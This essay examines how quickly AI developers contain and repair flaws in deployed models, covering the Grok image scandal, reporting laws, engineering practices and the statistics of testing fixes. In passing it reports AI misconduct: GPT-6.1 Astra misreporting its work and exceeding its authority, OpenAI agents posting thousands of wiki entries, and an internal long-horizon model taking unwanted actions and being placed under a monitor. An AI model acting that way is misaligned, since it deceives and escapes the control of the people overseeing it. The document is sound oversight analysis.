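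Developers can block particular actions, for example by requiring the user's approval before anything is deleted. This prevents a known mistake but not one that nobody anticipated, and a user who has to approve dozens of actions may stop reading them. Sharma's and Cunningham's filters were tested against requests for dangerous information, so their high success rates don't show whether filters would work on a model that misreports its work or exceeds its authority. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it did both.

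## How much of the delay is a decision, and do any rules set a deadline?

A company that can change a prompt or switch off a feature within hours may still take weeks to do it. If complexity causes the delay in fixing safety problems, most of that delay should come before anyone has a workable fix. Any delay after that comes from a decision or the lack of one.

In some incidents, it is easy to tell whether the delay was a decision. Claude Code ran at a lower default reasoning effort for 34 days, although Anthropic could have restored the old default at any time. The routing error that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 lasted 44 days, but for most of the first month nobody knew what to fix.

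Other incidents are harder to judge because a developer that hosts its own model can always withdraw it. It makes more sense to count delay as a choice only once the company has a remedy whose disruption is reasonable for the harm involved. Counting all delay from the first minute would be too strict, since a hospital shouldn't lose its software because a chatbot has started repeating itself. Complexity still matters under this standard, because if a flaw and a model's best abilities are in the same weights, the only quick remedy removes both, and managers will probably take longer to approve it.

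### How X responded to Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI, which owns X, added Grok's image-editing tools to the social network. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and Grok posted the result publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress people surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, which suggests that Grok made about 23,000 such images of children over 11 days.

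Complaints had begun much earlier. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Someone who worked on the image generator told them that requests to undress women had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

| Date | What happened | What Grok would still do |
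|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2026 | X threatens to suspend users who ask for illegal images | Everything it did before |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | Everything it did before |
| 8 January | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users | Sexualise photos for anyone who pays |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | The same |
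| 14 January | X stops the account from putting real people in revealing clothing, and promises wider blocks where such images are illegal | Produce sexual images in its app and on its website |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | Sexualise photos in private chats |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris offices, and the UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation | Not tested that week |

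In its 3 January statement, X blamed users for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) generated by Grok and announced no change to Grok, as the title of Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) indicates. The stricter limits came after California's attorney general opened an investigation and several countries blocked Grok or began their own inquiries, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

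These limits were incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cited reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. The rollout may still have been in progress then, but that can't explain what happened later in the month.

Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. With so few requests, the drop could be chance, so the tests don't show whether xAI had tightened Grok's safeguards between the two rounds.

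#### What was engineering and what was choice?

Some of the trouble was technical. X normally found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, and a newly generated image has no match. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that X's safety teams had difficulty working out which xAI team to contact with concerns, which is a structural problem in the organisation rather than the software. It may also have been difficult to define precisely what to block. After the January changes, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, though X may have written its rule too narrowly.

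None of this explains why X left the feature on. In July 2025, after 16 hours of antisemitic posts, xAI had stopped the same account from replying at all, so it knew how to act quickly. Image editing was also a separate feature, and X could have switched it off without losing the rest of Grok. The restriction of 8 January checked whether a user had paid before making an image, so X could also have refused everyone. X took eight days from the start of the surge to impose even that limit, and another six to restrict paying users. At the rate Conger and colleagues estimated, each of the first nine days added about 200,000 sexualised images of women.

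Musk attributed unexpected output to "adversarial hacking" and said that "we fix the bug immediately". But the Reuters reporters asked in plain English, without tricks, and sometimes added that the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so other companies already had safeguards that worked, at least on these prompts.

Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI had deliberately rolled back limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings, and that its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The employees' accounts are mostly anonymous, and neither company responded in detail. A former engineer has also sued xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

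The company also benefited while the images spread. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January. This doesn't prove that anyone delayed a fix to grow, and outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from indifference without xAI's internal records. Either way, the evidence indicates that most of the two-week delay was a choice.

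### The plan O'Brien and colleagues proposed

Two years before the Grok scandal, O'Brien and colleagues had set out how a developer could prepare for such decisions. *Deployment corrections* adapts the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins, and divides the response into four stages:

1. In preparation, the developer lists possible threats, decides what will trigger a response and who may order it, and agrees backup systems with customers whose work is safety-critical.
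2. Monitoring and analysis covers the search for signs of trouble, sorting real incidents from false alarms and passing serious ones to someone who can decide.
3. Execution begins with containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and continues with remediation, which fixes the cause. The developer also alerts governments and other companies.
4. Recovery and follow-up includes testing the repaired model, deciding whether to restore it, compensating customers and working out why nobody caught the problem earlier.

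The plan also gives developers five kinds of response: block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its features, forbid certain uses or shut it down. Developers can combine these. For example, they could remove a dangerous model from general use but keep it available to a list of approved hospitals.

An imagined case shows how preparation could shorten the decision. At one in the morning, a model starts giving replies unrelated to users' questions. Once more than 3% of replies are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five, the security team concludes that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but a written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without waiting. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was responsible.

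O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate to withdraw a model for several reasons. Doing so can break customers' products and damage the company's reputation. The company loses income during the outage, and customers may move to a competitor. It may also face legal claims if its contracts don't clearly allow it to withdraw the service. A cautious company takes these losses while less cautious rivals keep selling, and an open model may soon offer the same dangerous ability anyway.

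A 2023 paper proposes ways to help companies hesitate less before shutting down a model, including backup models, service credits and contracts that exempt safety shutdowns from guarantees of uninterrupted service. It also suggests that companies could pool the losses from a shutdown, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The paper was written mainly with catastrophes in mind and doesn't test whether these measures work.

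#### Did companies hesitate for these reasons?

Later events partly fit the paper's account. Two are consistent with its expectation that withdrawal is easier before other products rely on a model. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, when few customers could have come to depend on it, though it was also following a government order. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before it had any users. OpenAI's return of GPT-4o to paying users in August 2025 fits too, since people had become attached to it. The fear of losing customers has less support, because few of the projects in Kim's study switched to another company after their model was retired.

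The paper's largest omission is that users may like a flaw. It explains hesitation only by the cost of the remedy and the behaviour of competitors. Grok's image editing drew people to X, and OpenAI launched its flattering update in April 2025 partly because test users liked it. Backup systems and insurance wouldn't have helped in either case, because the company had a reason to keep the behaviour. The Grok case also weakens the idea that competition forces every company to be equally careless, since three large rivals were refusing the same requests.

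### The rules set deadlines for reports

Voluntary commitments did little to settle how fast companies should act. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found gaps in monitoring and incident response after release. Lawmakers have since filled some of these gaps, mostly by requiring companies to report incidents to the authorities.

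| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting | Duty to correct or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Developers must reduce serious risks, and the Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No fixed deadline |
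| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, and in use since August 2025 | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. No fixed deadline |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan that covers their response to incidents. No fixed deadline |
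| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |

A company can meet a reporting deadline long before it finishes the repair. Suppose it discovers a flaw on day 10, reports it on day 25 and removes it on day 200. It could have met a 15-day reporting rule even though users had the flaw for more than six months. A report may speed up the repair if the authority that receives it asks questions, but the rule doesn't guarantee that.

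The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. They might even discourage a company from looking closely for incidents.

Many flaws fall outside the rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, physical injury or a catastrophic risk, though it also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Grok's images would probably not have qualified.

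Even the broader European categories have gaps. AI agents from OpenAI wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but that the posts didn't clearly fit either category. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to publish one.

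#### Laws that come closer to requiring a repair

The EU AI Act requires faulty high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be corrected immediately, withdrawn or disabled, but amendments in 2026 postponed this duty until at least December 2027. The EU has also banned AI tools that undress people without their consent. That ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

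Laws on online platforms go further than most AI laws in requiring quick action. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to minimize how long the most serious illegal content stays online, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request. Both laws mainly cover content that people share, so a platform could delete each image on time while its model kept making new ones.

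What the UK law covers also depends on how a product works. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, come from an internet search or can be shared with other users of the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate the public account that X restricted on 14 January, but had much less power over the app that continued to produce the images.

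Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, yet X didn't mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Her argument is persuasive for Grok on X, because the required assessment should have exposed an obvious danger, but it is less helpful for a company that sells a model through an API and runs no social network.

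### Should the law set a deadline for repairs?

The case for a deadline is strongest when a company has a usable remedy and doesn't apply it. Users bear most of the harm during the delay, but they can't see the internal discussion or speed it up. A deadline would penalize delay. It would also protect cautious companies from losing business to rivals that leave a profitable flaw in place, which is one of the coordination problems O'Brien and colleagues describe. Engineers who wanted to act would have a legal reason to give their managers.

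One objection to deadlines is that they may force a company to release an untested fix. O'Brien and colleagues warn that remediation can take a lot of experimentation to confirm that the flaw is gone and that the repair hasn't caused new problems. Entanglement makes this a serious concern for any fix that changes a model's weights. Some causes also take longer to find than a strict deadline would allow. A 14-day limit would have expired before Anthropic started investigating its routing error.

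Which side is right in a particular case depends on how much harm waiting would cause and how likely an untested fix is to cause more. Suppose a flaw harms 100 people a day and proper testing would take five more days, so waiting harms 500. If an untested fix could introduce a fault that harms 2,000 people, and testing would have caught it, releasing the fix early is better only if the chance of such a fault is below 25%, the point at which the expected harm is also 500. A company rarely knows this probability, and lawmakers writing one rule for every model can't know it either.

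A law could set separate deadlines for containment and remediation. A company might get a few days to stop the harm by any available means, such as switching off a feature, and longer to build and test a lasting repair. X could have met such a containment deadline without training anything. But suddenly withdrawing a model that runs a medical helpline could hurt the people who depend on it, so the law would need to make exceptions for safety-critical customers or require them to have backups.

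A rule could also treat restoring a model separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company should sometimes have to wait for independent review before it offers a withdrawn model again. They compare this with vaccine trials. AstraZeneca had to get approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials after a pause in 2020. A rule like this would keep the first deadline from pushing companies to put a poorly tested model back into service.

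A repair deadline would also need a regulator that can enforce it quickly. Ofcom can require a company to take specific steps, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block a site (Ofcom, 2026). But it first has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, and had produced no findings on the illegal images. The European Commission's case was still pending in December.

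Informal pressure sometimes worked much faster. During the same investigation, Ofcom noticed that some users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X. It raised the problem with the company, which made "immediate changes".

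## Which practices make repairs fast and still safe?

Once a company decides to act, whether it can trust its fix depends largely on what its engineers prepared beforehand. Much of the advice on how to prepare predates chatbots. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) draws on Google's experience with systems such as ad-click prediction to provide a checklist of 28 tests for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so excellent infrastructure can't make up for poor monitoring.

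Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test on the checklist was in place at more than 80% of them. One team discovered that a thousand-line file preparing its model's inputs had no tests. The paper does not measure whether teams with high scores repaired faults faster, so the checklist is advice from experienced engineers rather than proof that the practices work.

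*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gives the shares as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems", which spread their work over many machines. Common causes included badly checked releases and overloaded servers. If chat services are similar, ordinary good engineering would shorten many of their repairs. But a review of outages would probably not count a model that gives dangerous advice while the service is running normally.

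### Noticing the flaw and narrowing the search

Continuous tests on live traffic reduce the time it takes to detect a problem. Software can send the same prompts through the public service every hour, so results can be compared from day to day. A grading model can also score a sample of real replies, which covers what users are currently asking. Breck and colleagues recommend checking live results because test data is always older than the requests a model is receiving. They suggest having people label some of those requests, which costs money and, in a chat product, reduces users' privacy.

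An average over all users can hide a fault that affects only some of them. One of the Google teams realised during its interview that it had no way to notice bad predictions confined to a single country. A chat service would need separate results for each language, cloud platform and major feature, with enough samples for each. The Microsoft incident studies provide only weak evidence in favour of automatic detection.

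Releasing one recorded change at a time helps with diagnosis, because a jump in complaints then suggests one likely cause. University of Washington course slides reproduce Google's analysis of its own postmortems, in which new software accounted for 37% of triggers and new configuration for 31%. A dated list of software and configuration changes would therefore have included the trigger about two-thirds of the time. Google's *Canarying Releases* notes that teams that release more often bundle fewer changes together, and that small releases are easier to roll back.

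Most of the delay comes from observing each change before making the next. If each change needs two days of observation, ten changes take 20 days one after another. For prompts and software, a team can test changes at the same time by switching each one on for a random half of users, independently of the other changes, and comparing the halves. It can't do this with changes to training, because every combination of changes would need its own model.

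A team that has already bundled 16 training changes can look for the cause of a flaw by repeatedly halving the set. It trains a model with eight of the changes, checks whether the flaw appears, and then splits whichever eight contains the cause. If a single change caused the flaw, this takes four rounds. In the earlier hypothetical schedule, each round of reinforcement learning and evaluation takes 15 days, so the search would take two months unless the company could train several versions at once.

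A record of how each model was trained can make such a search unnecessary. For every version, it would list the training data, the model that wrote each reused example, the reward signals and their weights, what the graders could see, and the earlier model weights from which training started. An engineer who finds a bad dataset can then look up, within minutes, every model trained on it. Breck and colleagues say it is crucial to know exactly which code produced a model, because someone responding to an incident may have to rerun training with corrected data.

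Keeping this record takes storage and discipline, and it complicates privacy because a company that must delete a user's data must also delete it from saved training sets. Even with the record, a second training run may not produce the same model. Breck and colleagues note that training is often not reproducible even with the same data and the same random starting point, partly because computers working in parallel may process examples in a different order.

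### Can AI agents find the cause?

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to investigate faults in its recommendation and ranking services. A lead agent proposes possible causes and sends other agents to collect evidence, following diagnostic procedures that the engineers responsible for each service helped to write. Diviner only advises, and people choose the remedy and carry it out.

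Diviner took a median of about 15 minutes to reach a conclusion. It identified the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and pointed investigators in a useful direction in 60%. When teams used it, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter. Meta did not assign Diviner to incidents at random, so differences between the incidents or teams may explain part of this reduction. The reduction was only 0–10% in groups that had not written procedures for their own services.

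A fairer comparison replayed past incidents using the same underlying model, once as an ordinary agent and once with Diviner's procedures and controls. The procedures and controls raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points and cut average running time by 52%. Written procedures seem to help people too. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites Google as reporting that a good playbook makes the average repair about three times faster.

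Diviner's weak spots are a reason to keep better records. It found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure faults, but only 38% of faults in publishing and managing models and 25% of those in experiment rollouts. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lower rates largely to missing evidence. Agents could not reliably trace an effect on users back to a particular published model, or see which users had been in which experiment at the time. A safety flaw introduced in training would be hard to trace for the same reason, and a better agent would not help if the necessary records had never been saved.

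A wrong diagnosis can also delay a repair if it sounds convincing. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that language models tend to fabricate plausible causes when incident reports contain little context. In one example, a model attributed failed file uploads to a generic backend problem when the real cause was a change to the software that distributes traffic.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 754 recreated cloud faults across two systems. The best scores were 78% on one system and 68% on the other. GPT-5 reached the right answer without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but a team should still ask for the evidence behind a diagnosis before acting on it. This evidence matters less when the proposed fix is a quick, safe rollback, because trying the rollback tests the diagnosis.

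#### More changes, more suspects

AI can also make repairs harder by increasing the number of changes that engineers have to understand. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises internal Meta figures that Reuters obtained. In a year, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, while new or improved features reaching users rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70%.

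Incidents per code change fell by more than half (1.4 / 3.2 = 0.44), and incidents per feature hardly changed. But the time employees spent repairing each incident rose by about 21%, as one would expect if each incident had more possible causes. Meta was also cutting staff and reorganising its work around AI, so we can't conclude from these figures that AI-written code was responsible.

Smaller projects provide better causal evidence. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30%, and the code became more complex. Both increases persisted and slowed later work. Most of the projects adopted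 Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so today's much stronger models may write cleaner code. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) similarly found that AI increased both the amount of software teams delivered and the instability of their releases.

I think AI diagnosis is still worth using despite this objection, because companies will use AI to write code whether or not they also use it to investigate faults. But the objection is a further reason to limit how much changes at once. An agent that finds a cause in 15 minutes saves little time if another agent made 200 changes that morning and they have to be checked before anyone can release the fix.

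### Keeping a remedy ready

An earlier version of a model is useful in an emergency only if it still works with today's prompts, filters and software. A team can keep it loaded on a small share of its machines and run every new safety test on both it and the current model. Reserving 5% of the machines for this costs far less than the second fleet that a blue/green deployment needs. A full rollback would still take time, but the team would already know that the earlier version runs and which safety tests it fails.

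A switch that turns off a single feature lets a company stop one kind of harm without shutting down the whole product. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) recommends that every risky change at Google have a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverses the change or shuts it down. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it. A switch must not depend on that kind of luck, and someone on duty must have permission to use it.

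A team can't test every combination of switches, but it can test each one alone and the few combinations it expects to need. An untested remedy can make things worse. During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried to relieve the servers by shedding load, but set off a chain of further failures. Walcer and colleagues concluded that a remedy's risk should be proportional to the severity of the problem.

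A developer that keeps a list of the products built on its model can see whom a fix will affect. For each product, the list could include a contact who can act, the output format the product needs and whether anyone's safety depends on it. Customers might also supply test cases, so that the developer could find a parser that a fix would break before releasing it. Breck and colleagues similarly recommend that a team within a company should follow announcements from every system it relies on and make sure that the people running those systems know the team uses them.

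Even a careful check can miss a dependent. In March 2022 Google removed a database field after deleting every use of it from the code. But one part of the payments system received updates slowly, and its live version still used the field, so customers could not complete transactions. A list of dependents therefore has to show which version each one is running. The list will never include every undeclared consumer, but a brief, announced trial of the new version would reveal some of them while the developer can still switch back.

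### How much testing does a fix need?

*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported in November that IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of their patches caused system failures. The right amount of testing depends on how small a problem the team needs to detect.

Suppose a team compares the old and new versions of a model on the same kind of prompt. If the true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent replies it needs from each version is about

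*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If harmful answers rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the top of the fraction is 0.002995 and the bottom is 0.000001, so *n* is about 23,500. The earlier rule of thumb gives only 16,000 because it assumes both versions vary equally.

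Sometimes a team only wants an upper limit on how often the new version fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound after a test with no failures.

| What the team wants to establish | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| Whether harmful answers have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 per version |
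| Whether harmful answers have risen from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 per version |
| Whether success on a pass-or-fail test has fallen from 70% to 67% | About 3,750 per version |
| Whether success has fallen from 70% to 60% | About 350 per version |
| That harmful answers are below 0.1% | 3,000 with no failures |

Showing that a fix works is much easier than showing that it has done no damage. If a flaw makes 5% of replies to certain questions harmful and the fix cuts this to 0.1%, about 160 replies from each version are enough to confirm the improvement. Detecting a small regression somewhere else takes thousands more.

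Generating the replies may take less time than reading them. A team that runs 100 prompts at once, each taking 30 seconds, gets 23,500 replies in about two hours. Ten people each reading one reply a minute would need about five eight-hour days. An automatic grader is faster, but its mistakes make the versions harder to compare. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, the team needs more than 100,000 replies from each version to detect the same rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

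Tests of agents are slower still. If each task takes four hours and the team can run 500 at once, 3,750 tasks take 30 hours for each version. Repeating the same few tasks also gives less information than the formula assumes, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

Entanglement multiplies the work because a team has to check many behaviours it never meant to change. If it runs 100 separate tests at 5% significance, about five would raise an alarm even if the fix changed nothing. Testing at 0.05% significance instead brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but takes about 2.4 times as many samples per test. Most teams could reasonably save the largest samples for the behaviours that would do the most harm.

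A temporary restriction can give a company time for these steps. In the previous section's example, releasing an untested fix made sense only if the fix had less than a 25% chance of causing a serious new fault. If switching off one feature prevents 90% of the harm during testing, that threshold falls to 2.5%. The company can then take the time to test properly, though people who used the feature safely lose it in the meantime. The tests have to run without the restriction, because otherwise the results will mostly reflect the restriction's effect instead of the fix's.

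### Releasing the fix in stages

A staged rollout, or canarying, exposes a new version to a small share of traffic before it reaches everyone. Walcer and colleagues recommend staged rollouts for every change, after a configuration update that seemed safe disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. Staged rollouts also catch faults that tests on the model alone can miss, such as weights that the live servers can't load.

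Many of the teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed used canary releases, usually because their release software made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another. Using canaries in an emergency therefore seems to depend on building the tools long beforehand.

Rare harms are hard to detect in small rollout stages. If a service gets 500,000 relevant requests a day, a 1% stage needs nearly five days to collect 23,500 replies, while a 10% stage needs about half a day. The team also has to compare the two versions directly, because a doubling of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2% in 1% of traffic raises the overall rate only to 0.101%, a change too small to notice on a dashboard. This is one way a slow rollout can hide a problem, a danger that Lorin Hochstein pointed out in an article summarised in SRE Weekly's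 *Issue #496*.

Releasing a safety fix in stages also leaves everyone outside the early stages with the old flaw. Suppose the fix reaches 1% of users for two days, then 10% for two days, then 50% for two days, and then everyone. Over those six days, the flaw does as much harm as it would in 4.8 days with no fix. A company might sensibly use larger, shorter stages for a well-tested correction to a dangerous flaw than for a new feature. Keeping the temporary restriction in place for users still on the old version would reduce the harm done during a slow rollout.

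If a stage goes badly, the team needs a rollback it has already practised. Breck and colleagues advise operators to rehearse rollbacks in normal conditions, and Walcer and colleagues compare an untested recovery plan to using a ladder for the first time in a fire. Each month, for example, a team might move a small share of users to the earlier version and back, timing each step and checking that saved data still works. This briefly gives some users an older model and takes engineers away from other work. The evidence for rehearsing comes from experience with outages, and neither group reports a trial comparing teams that rehearse with teams that don't.

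### How OpenAI paused an internal model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a repair that used several of these practices. OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and only a limited group inside the company could use it, under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

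OpenAI then turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. A new monitor reviewed a task as a whole instead of judging each action separately, and could pause the work and alert the user. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious breach of the safeguards. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately strict and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

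The pause was easier than withdrawing a public product would have been, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and no customer's software depended on the model. Employees still lost a tool that was speeding up their research. The limited release also kept the number of people exposed small while OpenAI learned what its tests had missed.

The replay is weaker evidence than the weeks of monitored use that followed. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model may not try the same action again, and it has not published the number of replays. Even if there had been 30 replays with no serious miss, the rate of serious misses in similar situations could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three.

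Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but argued that most of the changes catch unwanted actions without fixing what leads the model to attempt them. He thought better memory for instructions might help a little, but that a model that prioritises finishing its task over following its instructions will keep finding new ways around them as it becomes more capable. He would accept monitoring as an extra defence for an already trustworthy model, but not as the main repair.

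OpenAI says that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which suggests that the training did more than Mowshowitz allows. But OpenAI has not published how often the model attempted unwanted actions before and after that training. Those rates, measured with the monitor recording but not intervening, would show how much of the improvement came from the model itself.
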